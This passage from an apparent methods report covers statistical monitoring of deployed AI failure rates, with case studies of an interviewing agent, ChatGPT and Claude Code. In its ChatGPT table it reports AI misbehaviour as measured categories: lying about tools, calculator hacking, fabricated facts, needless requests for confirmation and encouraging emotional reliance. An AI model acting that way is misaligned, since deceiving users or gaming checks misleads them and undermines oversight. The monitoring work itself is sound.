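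Better sampling removes most of the clustering by user. In a random sample of 1,000 from a million weekly conversations, only about five pairs would come from the same user, even if every user had ten conversations. A smaller operator can sample at most one conversation per user, but light users then count as much as heavy ones unless the operator weights the results.

Sampling cannot remove the correlation caused by a fault that affects all users at once, such as a search index that breaks for a day. The whole batch is then correlated, so *m* is the batch size, and a correlation of just 0.001 among 1,000 conversations doubles the variance of the failure count. A true failure rate that varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points, but has no lasting drift, has the same effect.

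### Allowing for extra scatter

When the extra scatter is normal for the process, the operator can use an overdispersed count model. In one such model, each week's failure rate is drawn from a beta distribution with mean μ and weight ν, so the weekly failure count is beta-binomial with ρ = 1/(ν + 1). The Poisson equivalent is the negative binomial distribution. Lambros and Wilson used a negative binomial model for their incident counts and corrected for misclassified incidents.

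Wider limits delay detection. With 45% extra variance, the operator has to raise the alarm level from 20 failures to 23 to get back to one false alarm in about 300 weeks. The average delay in detecting a rise from 1% to 2% then grows from 1.9 weeks to about 3.3. For a rise from 1% to 1.3%, it grows from 24 weeks to about 42.

The greater danger is that the model counts drift as random scatter. If an operator estimated the extra variance from all twelve weeks of the invented data, the ratio would be 22.7/11, or about 2.1. The forecast would then have a mean of 13 failures and a standard deviation of 5, and the 22 failures in week 12 would look unremarkable. The operator should estimate the extra variance from a baseline that shows no trend, and check whether weeks with many failures tend to follow one another.

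Eight baseline weeks are too few to determine how much extra variance to allow. Their ratio is 2.8/7, or 0.4, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.7. Although the counts varied unusually little in those weeks, they are still compatible with a 45% increase in variance. An operator with so little history should at least check how the alarm rule would behave under that increase.

### A long run without failures

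Correlation also affects what an operator can conclude from seeing no failures. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes an assessor who wants to show that a nuclear plant's protection system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. The model has two unknowns: the failure rate *x*, and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. The results are independent if λ equals *x*, but failures and successes both come in longer runs if λ is larger.

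The assessor states a distribution for *x* and their degree of doubt about independence, for example a 5% probability that results are positively correlated. They do not have to choose a complete prior for both unknowns, because the calculation finds the prior that fits those statements and gives the least confidence in the system.

At first, this cautious confidence rises with each successful test, almost as fast as it would under independence. Then it peaks and falls towards zero, however small the doubt about positive correlation, because a perfectly correlated system either fails every test in a run or passes them all. Even if its failure rate is slightly worse than 1 in 10,000, it will pass a run of any length with a probability of about 0.9999. Once the run of successes is long enough, perfect correlation fits the data better than independent tests of a system with a low failure rate.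 Doubts about negative correlation had no noticeable effect.

Confidence in this example levels off instead of declining if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults. With a 70% probability of no faults and a 5% probability of positive correlation, the limit is about 93%. An isolated failure is also evidence against perfect correlation, because a perfectly correlated system could not fail once and then recover. Salako and Zhao show in their follow-up that an assessor can therefore sometimes be more confident after a few isolated failures than after none.

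The fall to zero depends on an extreme form of correlation, which a random sample across many users and days makes implausible. The paper also mentions two ordinary reasons for an unbroken run of successes. The tests may be unrepresentatively easy, or the check for failures may be broken. Both can happen to a weekly monitor. At a 1% failure rate, a batch of 1,000 would contain no failures about once in 23,000 weeks, so a sudden count of zero almost certainly means that something upstream has stopped working. The paper's model does not cover changes caused by software updates, so it can test a claim that the failure rate is low but cannot detect drift.

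### An unchanged mix of use

As in the earlier example, suppose that agentic tasks, in which the system takes several steps on its own, fail 3% of the time and chat conversations fail 0.5% of the time. If the agentic share grows from 20% to 60%, the overall failure rate goes from 1% to 2%, which is enough to explain the rise in the invented data.

Standardisation removes this effect by applying the same weights every week:

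$$\hat p_{\text{std}}=\sum_j w_j\,\frac{k_j}{n_j},$$

where *w<sub>j</sub>* is the share of task type *j* in the baseline period, and *k<sub>j</sub>* and *n<sub>j</sub>* are its failures and sampled conversations this week. After the shift, an average batch contains 400 chats with 2 failures and 600 agentic tasks with 18. The standardised rate is 0.8 × 2/400 + 0.2 × 18/600, or 1%, so the system is performing as it did before.

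Users still meet twice as many failures, even though the standardised rate is flat. With a million conversations a week, failures have risen from 10,000 to 20,000. The operator needs the standardised rate to tell whether the system has deteriorated, and the overall rate to judge how much harm it is doing. If the growth in agentic tasks' share is permanent, it is a reason to make the system more reliable at them.

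A shift in the mix can also hide a deterioration. Suppose the agentic share falls from 20% to 8% while the failure rate on agentic tasks doubles to 6%. The overall rate falls slightly to 0.94%, but the standardised rate rises to 1.6%.

Standardisation becomes noisy when a batch contains few tasks of a given type. If a batch includes only 20 agentic tasks, one failure among them adds a percentage point to the standardised rate. Standardisation also gives no weight to task types that did not exist during the baseline period, so the operator has to track new types separately until there is enough data to choose new weights.

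Hospitals have used a related method for decades. A standardised mortality ratio divides the observed deaths by the number expected for the patients admitted, and multiplies by 100. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) examined two English hospitals whose combined ratio jumped from 99 to 118 in a year. Observed deaths had barely changed, but expected deaths had fallen, especially at one hospital, where they stayed below average for ten months in a row.

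Its patients did not seem any healthier. Their average age and the share of emergencies were fairly stable, and they were staying longer. But staff were recording fewer diagnoses per admission, so the statistical model rated patients as healthier. Mohammed and Stevens concluded that this probably explained part of the rise, though they could not say how much.

An AI monitor has the same weakness if a classifier assigns the task types. Suppose that, after the shift to 60% agentic tasks, the classifier starts labelling half of the agentic tasks as chat. The "chat" group now has 11 failures in 700 conversations, and the standardised rate jumps from 1% to nearly 1.9%. The operator should therefore keep the classifier's version fixed and check a sample of its labels.

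How much adjusting for case mix matters depends on how quickly the mix changes. *Application of Variable Life Adjusted Displays (VLAD) on Victorian Admitted Episodes Dataset* calls this adjustment crucial to any analysis of variation between hospitals. However, *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates* found that charts of raw and adjusted death rates for heart bypass surgery in New York State largely flagged the same unusual periods. *A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations* describes two hospitals where charts adjusted only for differences between patients missed changes that appeared after further adjustment for seasonal peaks.

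An AI product's users can change faster than a hospital's patients. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for the jobs that Zara's operator, micro1, posted in April, and 44% for those posted in August. Zhang and Esposito could not standardise for this change, or for the growing share of software roles, because the scored recordings had no job or candidate identifier. An operator should store the task type, user group and language with every sampled output from the start. The share of each is easy to monitor because the operator can count it across all traffic without marking any outputs.

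### An unchanged measurement

A new grader can create the appearance of drift or hide it. Zara's raw quality score was flat from March to August, with a trend of 0.002 standard deviations a month. But a stricter reviewer had joined in May, and adjusting for who scored each recording showed a clear improvement of 0.10 a month. The same reviewer was more lenient about critical failures, so applying a single strictness correction to both measures would have been wrong for one of them.

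Operators can test whether reviewers' standards are constant by having them score some of the same batches. The two main reviewers shared nine batches. The same reviewer always gave higher quality scores, but the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is more variation than chance would explain (p = 0.015). The gap is steady enough to adjust a trend over several months, but not to judge a single batch. It would not change if both reviewers became stricter by the same amount, so operators also need to re-mark stored outputs.

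The recording system can fail as well. In August, micro1's engineers noted that when a candidate reconnected during an interview, a second recording had overwritten the first. A reviewer watching the remaining recording would probably have marked lost data or sound out of sync with the picture. Synchronisation faults made up 73% of Zara's critical failures, and nobody knows how many came from the recording rather than the agent.

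A constant definition of failure can also miss a new kind of failure. On a test version of Zara, one reviewer's average overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9 between late spring and early summer, while the scores on the nine-part technical checklist barely changed. Bajaj calls this evaluation blindness, meaning that the system is failing but every measure in use looks normal. An easy safeguard is to ask graders for an overall rating alongside the failure mark. If the rating fell while the failure rate stayed flat, the operator would know to read the outputs and perhaps widen the definition.

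### Reactions to the monitor

The forecast assumes that nobody reacts to the monitor. Operators should hope this assumption fails, because an alarm is meant to prompt a repair. But a repair changes the process that the forecast describes, and the repair's apparent effect can be misleading.

Even a useless repair will usually appear to work. Suppose a stable system with a 1% failure rate averages 10 failures a week. An unlucky week with 20 failures sets off the alarm, and an engineer changes the prompt. If the change does nothing, the expected count for the next week is still 10, so failures will probably fall anyway. The week that triggered the alarm is a bad baseline because the operator chose it for its high failure count.

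A fair test applies the repair to a random half of the traffic. If the repair cuts the rate from 2% to 1%, and the operator marks 500 conversations a week from each half, about four weeks of data would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided 5% test. If the failures are harmful, leaving half the users with a faulty system for a month is hard to justify, so the operator can instead repair everything at once and compare the old and new versions on stored inputs.

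Engineers may also fix the measured failures and leave similar ones unfixed. If the monitor counts wrong refund amounts, a change that makes the assistant refuse to discuss refunds will lower the count without helping users. The operator can guard against this by also counting refusals and unfinished tasks, and by withholding some of the marked outputs from the people who tune the system.

Users react to failures whether or not they know about the monitor. Those who have had bad results with agentic tasks may stop trying them, which lowers the overall failure rate even though nothing has been fixed. Others may retry, which adds conversations of the kind that fails. Both reactions show up as changes in the mix of use or the number of conversations per user. Graders who know that an alarm has gone off may look harder for failures, so they should grade batches without knowing the week or whether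 the alarm has gone off.

Zara's records show how hard it is to trace these reactions afterwards. Evaluation results arrived every fortnight for five months, but production changed only three times, and nobody cited an evaluation finding in the change log. Zhang and Esposito therefore do not claim that the evaluations caused the improvement. An operator who wants to know whether monitoring helps should record which finding led to each repair.

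### What to check after an alarm

If the failures could seriously harm people, the operator should limit the damage first, for example by returning to an earlier version, and investigate afterwards. Otherwise, it makes sense to begin with the checks that take little effort and that later ones depend on. Mohammed and Stevens describe a similar rule for hospitals, the pyramid model, in which investigators start with the data and move up to the quality of care only when the evidence justifies it.

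1. **Pipeline and denominator.** The operator compares the number of conversations sampled with the number planned, and looks for duplicates, broken transcripts and missing hours. It is important to check failures and conversations separately. If a logging fault loses half of the successful conversations, the observed rate nearly doubles without a single extra failure.

2. **Grader.** The current grader marks a stored batch from the baseline period again. If it now finds many more failures in the same outputs, the measurement has changed. People should also read the new failures, which at 20 a week takes little time.

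3. **Mix of use.** The operator compares the shares of task types, languages and user groups with those in the baseline period, and calculates the standardised rate. If the standardised rate is normal, the extra failures come from a change in what people ask for. If one task type accounts for the rise, the remaining checks can concentrate on it.

4. **Change log.** The operator lists every change to the model, prompt, tools and data before the estimated start of the rise. Timing alone is weak evidence when changes are frequent. If Zara's 27 groups of code changes had come at random, about 70% of all seven-day periods would have contained at least one. Reversing a suspected change for part of the traffic is a better test.

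5. **The model on stored inputs.** The current system answers inputs from the baseline period again, and the same grader marks the new answers. With 3,000 such inputs, the operator would expect about 30 failures at the old rate of 1% and about 60 if the rate had doubled. A clear rise points to the system, including any update that the vendor did not announce. If there is no rise, the inputs have probably changed in a way that the recorded task types do not capture.

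Replaying inputs works best for self-contained questions. An agent that searches the web or edits a database may encounter different conditions on the second run, so the operator needs stored copies of what its tools returned. A test that uses these copies won't detect faults in the live tools.

More than one check can reveal a cause, so the operator should estimate how many extra failures each cause accounts for. If a stricter grader explains half of a rise, for example, the operator still has to explain the other half. If none of the checks reveals a cause, the operator should take a larger sample the following week and leave the alarm's reference unchanged.

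### Starting a new baseline

The operator needs a new baseline after a change in the failure definition, the unit or the grader, because the old counts no longer measure the same thing as the new ones, unless the operator can regrade enough old outputs to connect the two series. After a lasting change in the mix of use, the operator needs new weights and can also apply them to the old batches. A release that changes the failure rate justifies a new baseline only once someone has accepted the new rate.

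A new baseline is usually unnecessary after a successful repair. If the failure rate has returned to normal, the new counts should fit the old forecast, so checking that they do is a useful test of the repair.

Restarting the baseline just to silence an alarm can make later increases harder to detect, even if the new baseline weeks look stable. In the invented data, weeks 9 to 12 have a dispersion statistic of 0.8 on 3 degrees of freedom, so they look stable, at a failure rate of 1.98%. If the operator made them the new baseline, a 1% tail check would raise an alarm at about 33 failures instead of 20. If the failure rate then rose by half, to 3%, the check would raise an alarm in only about one week in three.

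Repeatedly restarting the baseline can hide a large cumulative rise in the failure rate. If the rate rises by 30% four times and the operator restarts the baseline after each rise, the rate ends at nearly three times its original value, although the chart has never shown a rise of more than 30%.

The operator can prevent it by requiring a written reason and a named person for every restart, and by showing the original baseline next to the new one on the chart. An absolute limit on the failure rate, based on the harm failures cause, should stay in force through every restart.

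## What tracking has shown in deployed AI systems

Three published cases show how parts of the method work in practice: the interviewing agent Zara, OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the coding agent Claude Code, which an outside group called MarginLab tests every day. None of them covers the whole sequence from sampled counts to a Bayesian forecast and an alarm, though Zara's records come closest.

### Zara and the stricter reviewer

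Zara conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week, and about every two weeks reviewers scored a small sample of the recordings. They checked nine technical points, such as latency and conversation structure, and separately marked critical failures. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine points into a quality score and measured changes in units of that score's standard deviation across recordings.

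Their estimate has two stages. The first separates the reviewers from the agent:

$$y_{irt}=\theta_t+\gamma_r+\varepsilon_{irt}.$$

Here *y<sub>irt</sub>* is the score that reviewer *r* gave recording *i* in batch *t*, θ*<sub>t</sub>* is the agent's quality in that batch, γ*<sub>r</sub>* is the reviewer's leniency, and the last term is everything specific to one recording. Quality and leniency can be estimated separately only because both reviewers scored some of the same batches. Reviewer A scored part or all of every batch, and Reviewer B joined on 21 May and scored about half of each batch from then on.

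Reviewer B's quality scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A's on the same batches, which hid most of a real improvement. A was the only reviewer on 9 May. On 10 August, B scored 112 of 260 recordings (43%), which lowered the batch average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34. Between those dates, the raw average rose by only 0.13, while the average adjusted for the reviewer difference rose by 0.48. From March to August, the adjusted and smoothed score rose by 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07.

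The batch a recording came from explained 1.4% of the variation in quality scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. Reviewer B's strictness also varied across the nine points on the checklist. B scored latency 1.40 standard deviations lower than reviewer A did, but conversation structure only 0.13 lower, and the two agreed on whether sound and picture were in sync. They differed most where the checklist asked for a judgement of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. This is another reason to define failures by events that either happened or did not.

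B's extra strictness was only roughly constant, so Zhang and Esposito checked the correction by using only A's scores. The quality score then rose by 0.124 a month, compared with 0.102 after the correction, so the improvement does not depend on the correction.

The second stage smooths the adjusted batch estimates with the local-level model. The usual formula would give a batch with no critical failures a sampling variance of zero, so the smoother would treat its estimate as exact. To prevent this, Zhang and Esposito calculate a minimum variance from the Jeffreys estimate, (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1). For the last batch, which had no critical failures in 35 recordings, this gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the smoother treats that zero as weak evidence.

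The smoothed curve for critical failures peaks in May, but micro1 did not have this curve at the time because each point also uses later batches. Reviewing caused a further delay, since half of the scores in a batch typically arrived more than a week after the interviews and an alarm would have had to wait for them.

The model also assumes normal distributions, which fit rare failures badly. Four weeks after the last batch, the forecast for the critical-failure rate has a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. A 95% range around the August estimate of 2.5% would run from −1.2% to 6.2%, but a failure rate can't be negative. Modeling changes in the rate as steps in the log-odds would have kept the range between 0% and 100%.

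### How long Zara's results stayed useful

Zhang and Esposito asked how soon micro1's knowledge would go out of date if it stopped evaluating and released nothing new. If *P* is the variance of the latest estimate and *q* is the variance of a week's movement, the variance after *s* weeks is *P* + *qs*. It reaches the square of some important change *D* after

$$s=\frac{D^2-P}{q}\ \text{weeks}.$$

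For *D* they used the change in the quality score around the 12 April release, 0.20 standard deviations, the largest around any release. They estimated a typical weekly step of 0.086 from the periods without a release. These values give about five weeks, with an interval from 1 to 21 weeks.

The interval is wide because 14 batches are too few to estimate the size of a weekly step precisely. More seriously, adding a free jump in late May to the model reduced the estimated weekly step for the quality score to zero. The five-week estimate therefore rests mostly on one unexplained jump, and it assumes gradual movement that may not have occurred. A more cautious reading is that a change as large as a major release happened once in five months without appearing in the change log.

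The figure also applies only to the quality score. For critical failures, the change around the April release was 4.7 percentage points and the typical weekly step was 0.76 points, so the same formula gives about eight months. An operator should do this calculation for the failure that matters and the smallest change worth acting on, since the answer depends on both.

### What Zara's records could not settle

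Even the effect of a release was hard to establish. Testing the change in the quality score around 12 April gave p = 0.008 when every recording was treated as independent, but p = 0.29 when the four batches were treated as the units. Recordings in the same batch share whatever was different about that fortnight, so hundreds of them can provide little more information about a release than one batch average.

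Zhang and Esposito also looked at 23 April, when the vendor launched a model version that Zara did not use. The quality score barely moved, as expected, but critical failures appeared to rise by 4.0 percentage points. This comparison shared two batches with the one for the release eleven days earlier and included the same rise. Separating the effects of two events so close together would require more frequent batches.

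Support tickets gave some outside confirmation that Zara improved. From May to September, interview-related tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, and by about 7% a month per interview. The total number of interview-related tickets did not fall, because the number of interviews roughly doubled. The ticket records began only on 4 May, so they can't be used to check the rise in critical failures in April. Users recruited in the summer may also have been more or less willing to complain than earlier ones.

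Every interview came from a system under evaluation, so there was no comparison group to show whether the evaluations caused the improvement. Zhang and Esposito instead checked whether code changes tended to follow evaluation results. Of the 27 groups of code changes, 63% came within seven days after a batch's scores arrived, compared with 67% expected by chance. But when they simulated engineers who always acted on the findings, with delays of up to three weeks, this test detected the link only 37% of the time.

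They could still calculate how much of the drop in tickets the program would have to cause to pay for itself. Reviewers' pay was \$7,806 a month. In September, candidates filed about 428 fewer interview tickets than they would have if the ratio of interview to technical tickets had stayed at its May level. At an assumed cost to the company of \$100 per ticket, the program would break even if it caused 18% of that reduction. The average reduction over the whole summer was much smaller, so using September alone makes the program look better.

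### Twenty failure categories in ChatGPT

Williams and colleagues used a far larger dataset from OpenAI, about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. A fixed model grader checked them for 20 kinds of failure. The sample excluded business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

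The study made two forecasts of GPT-5.4's failure rates. One came from running the new model on old conversations, and the other came from assuming that each type of failure would stay as common as it was under GPT-5.2. The table compares the two forecasts for six categories, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | No-change forecast | Simulated forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
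| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Simulation had a better log score than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). A few common failures largely determine that average. Simulation scored much worse on fabricated facts and much better on lying about tools, and these two differences almost cancel. Most of the remaining difference comes from calculator hacking, where simulation was wrong by a factor of 21.

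Simulation looked better than assuming no change when the failure rate had changed a lot. Its forecast was closer to the true rate, measured as a ratio, in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. (Jeffreys smoothing kept these ratios finite when a count was zero.) The 8 of 11 result is weaker evidence for simulation than it seems, because it covers only categories where assuming no change was bound to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5, and an operator can't identify those categories in advance. These results are a reason to run both forecasts and look closely wherever they disagree.

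Across the three model changes, simulation correctly predicted whether a failure would become more or less common in 84% of the cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the categories for which OpenAI also had deliberately difficult prompts, simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the typical simulated rate was off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

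Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release and a revised set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. They later found a copying error in the no-change forecast for fabricated facts, which was entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The error had favoured simulation. Correcting this one baseline rate, out of 20, moved the overall p-value from 0.20 to 0.66, probably a larger change than any modelling choice made.

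### Whether ChatGPT's failure rates were ever stable

The new model changed most of the rates by more than chance would. If an operator had used the Poisson–gamma model to forecast GPT-5.4's counts from about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, each with one marked reply, the forecast variance for the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations would have been 4.5 times the expected count (1 + 700/200). The actual count would have been more than two standard deviations from the forecast in 13 of the 20 categories.

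For hateful content, the forecast would have been 125 failures, give or take 24, but the actual rate implies about 273. For self-harm, the forecast would have been 36, give or take 13, and the actual rate implies about 26. The self-harm rate fell by a factor of 1.4, but that could easily have been due to chance. A monitor that kept its ordinary forecast through this release would have raised alarms in more than half of the categories, so the operator would have needed new forecasts for many of them at once.

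The rates also changed while a model stayed in service. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In the median category, the rate varied more within a deployment than it changed from one model to the next. Above the 75th percentile, the reverse was true, and the largest changes came with new models.

They note that OpenAI also updated its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, during these periods, so the weekly movement shouldn't be read as drift in an unchanged system. Chance probably contributed as well. GPT-5's 200,000 conversations cover nearly 14 weeks, or about 15,000 a week. A failure with a rate of 15 per 100,000, near the middle of the 20 categories, would appear about twice a week. The counts from two weeks with that same true rate would differ by a factor of two or more about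 six times in ten.

A model like the one used for Zara would show how much of the variation is real change rather than sampling noise. Until someone fits one, these data support only the weaker claim that an operator cannot assume a constant rate between model releases.

### What OpenAI learned about replaying conversations

Running a new system on stored inputs is also a way to investigate an alarm, but the replay itself can change the failure rate. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the failure rates with the same model's rates in production, so any difference had to come from the replay. These differences were the main source of the largest forecast errors. If the replay had matched production perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

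An operator should therefore first replay the original conversations with the unchanged system. If the failure rate in the replay differs from the original rate, the replay is unreliable for that type of failure, and any difference measured with the new version may come more from the testing environment than from the change to the system.

Agents are harder to replay, so OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of its employees' coding sessions. A third model then tried to pick the real session from a pair. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses, and read-only copies of network services. This is encouraging, but the simulation may still differ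 from real sessions in ways that the third model did not detect and that affect a rare failure.

The study also roughly indicates how many conversations are needed to find a kind of failure that nobody has defined yet. The team assumed that its audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a failure needs a rate of at least 2.9 per 100,000 to have a 99.5% chance of appearing that often. The audit found no new kind of failure in GPT-5.4's production conversations, but it would have found calculator hacking in simulated conversations for the earlier GPT-5.1 before that model's release.

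### MarginLab's daily test of a coding agent

MarginLab tracks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from outside the company. It gives the agent 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of software engineering problems with automatic tests, and also reports weekly and monthly results. It runs the tasks through the same command-line program that customers use, so it can detect faults in that program as well as in the model.

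*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the differences the tracker needed for statistical significance at the 5% level in a version from later in 2026. The last column shows the binomial model's values for a pass rate of 58%.

| Period | Task runs | Tracker's threshold | Binomial threshold at 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 13.8 points | 13.7 points |
| One week | 350 | 4.8 points | 5.2 points |
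| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |

One day's results are very weak evidence of a change. If the pass rate fell from 58% to 54%, the daily result would cross the threshold on only about one day in twelve. In a Hacker News discussion copied by the site frontpage, a co-author of the related benchmark SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That is at least 1,500 runs, which would make a daily estimate about as precise as MarginLab's monthly one. MarginLab's developer put the cost of 50 daily runs at \$100 to \$150 at ordinary prices, so 1,500 would cost \$3,000 to \$4,500 a day.

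The discussion began in late January 2026, when the tracker showed a significant fall of about 4 points over the past month. Suppose the rate fell from 58% to 54%, with the 54% measured over 1,400 runs. If 58% were the known normal rate, the fall would be three standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.002. If 58% were itself an estimate from an earlier 1,400 runs, the test would have to account for the uncertainty in both figures, and the p-value would be 0.03. The length of the baseline can therefore change the p-value by more than a factor of ten.

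Both calculations treat every run as independent. If MarginLab repeats the same tasks each day, the daily pass rate should vary less than this implies, as with any fixed test set. For example, if the agent passed half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 26% of the time, the daily pass rate would have a standard deviation of 5.3 points instead of 7.0. Server trouble or a software update that affected a whole day's runs would increase the variation. The spread of the tracker's past daily results is the best guide to which effect is larger.

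### What repeated checks do to the alert

One commenter in the Hacker News discussion suggested that the tracker correct for multiple comparisons. Without a correction, a stable agent with a 2.5% chance of a significantly low reading each day has a 53% chance of at least one in 30 days.

The monthly average is somewhat better. It changes little from day to day, so 30 daily checks amount to far fewer than 30 independent tests. But the chance of a false alarm still grows as the checks continue. By a standard approximation for moving averages, someone who checked the four-week average of a stable agent every day for a year would have about a three-in-four chance of seeing a significant fall. A fall of three standard errors would still appear in about one stable year in ten. The January alert is therefore fair evidence of a real fall if the baseline was long, and weak evidence if it was short.

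A CUSUM could monitor the same runs with a known false-alarm rate. If MarginLab designed one to detect a fall from 58% to 54%, with an average of one false alarm a year, it would take about 20 days on average to detect the fall with 50 independent runs a day, and a day or two with 1,500. At its current size, the tracker is suited to declines that last for weeks, and no choice of threshold can make it a reliable daily alarm for a fall this small.

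A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team partly explained the January alert, replying that the company had introduced a fault in the program around the model on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. They did not say how much the fault had affected results. The fault can hardly explain the whole 4-point fall in the 28-day average, because results on each of the three affected days would have had to be about 37 points lower. The rest may have come from chance, an earlier change or a baseline that was too high. The alert may therefore have reflected a real problem that week but not a decline over the whole month.

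### Faults that Anthropic's own tests missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an earlier decline, in which three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's responses worse between August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Users complained before Anthropic had identified the problem, and the company admitted that it had taken too long to notice it.

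Anthropic said its benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small trial releases did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Scores on a test that checks only the finished task can therefore stay flat while users see more errors along the way. Privacy controls also made the complaints harder to investigate by limiting which conversations engineers could read.

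One of the bugs was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on unrelated operations and whether debugging tools were running. An engineer who tries a reported prompt once and gets a good answer learns almost nothing about such a bug. It raises the failure rate over many requests, which can be measured with a random sample of production traffic.

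A small weekly sample might still have missed the routing error. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that the error affected 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, in its worst hour. If an operator spread 1,000 sampled requests evenly over a week, about six would come from that hour, and about one of those would have gone to the wrong server. Complaints can come from any of the traffic, so they can reveal a short fault sooner than any random sample of practical size.

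A 2026 fault in Claude Code shows the same problem with a narrow group of users. On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour (InfoQ, 2026). Because of a bug, the change cleared reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent gradually lost the record of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April and reported that it had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by its own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause.

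Suppose that 5% of sessions had been idle for an hour and that such a bug raised their failure rate from 1% to 10%. The overall failure rate would rise from 1% to only 1.45%. A monitor that sampled 1,000 sessions a week and raised an alarm at 20 failures would do so in about one week in ten. The fault lasted about two weeks, so the operator would have had less than a one in five chance of an alarm.

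The operator can find the fault in the same sample if they were already recording which sessions were idle before the bug appeared. In 50 idle sessions, the expected number of failures is normally 0.5. Three or more would occur in about 1.4% of normal weeks and in nearly 90% of weeks with the fault. Each extra group the operator checks brings more false alarms, so they can use the change log to choose which groups to check. For example, if a release changes how the program treats idle sessions, they can check those sessions in the following weeks.

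### What a direct field test would need

Zhang and Esposito, OpenAI, and MarginLab do not compare alarm rules on drifts with known dates, so their records cannot show whether a Bayesian monitor would have given fewer false alarms than a control chart or detected the same changes sooner.

Incidents like Anthropic's could supply such dates. An operator with stored weekly batches could test several alarm rules on data from before, during and after each known fault. The operator would give each rule only the data available at the time and choose its threshold beforehand from a separate stable period.

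A single system has few faults with known dates, which makes it hard to compare detection rules. If a rule catches 8 out of 10 faults, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 44% to 97%, which is too wide to rank it against most alternatives. False-alarm rates are just as hard to measure. If a rule raises no alarms in 100 stable weeks, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false alarms are more than about 33 weeks apart on average. Companies would probably have to pool their records to get a useful comparison.

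Planted failures can fill part of the gap. The operator adds known failures to copies of past batches at a chosen rate and date, and repeats this thousands of times with different draws. If the operator adds them after grading, this tests only the alarm's arithmetic. Adding them before grading takes more work but also tests whether the grader notices them, which is the step that went wrong with Zara.
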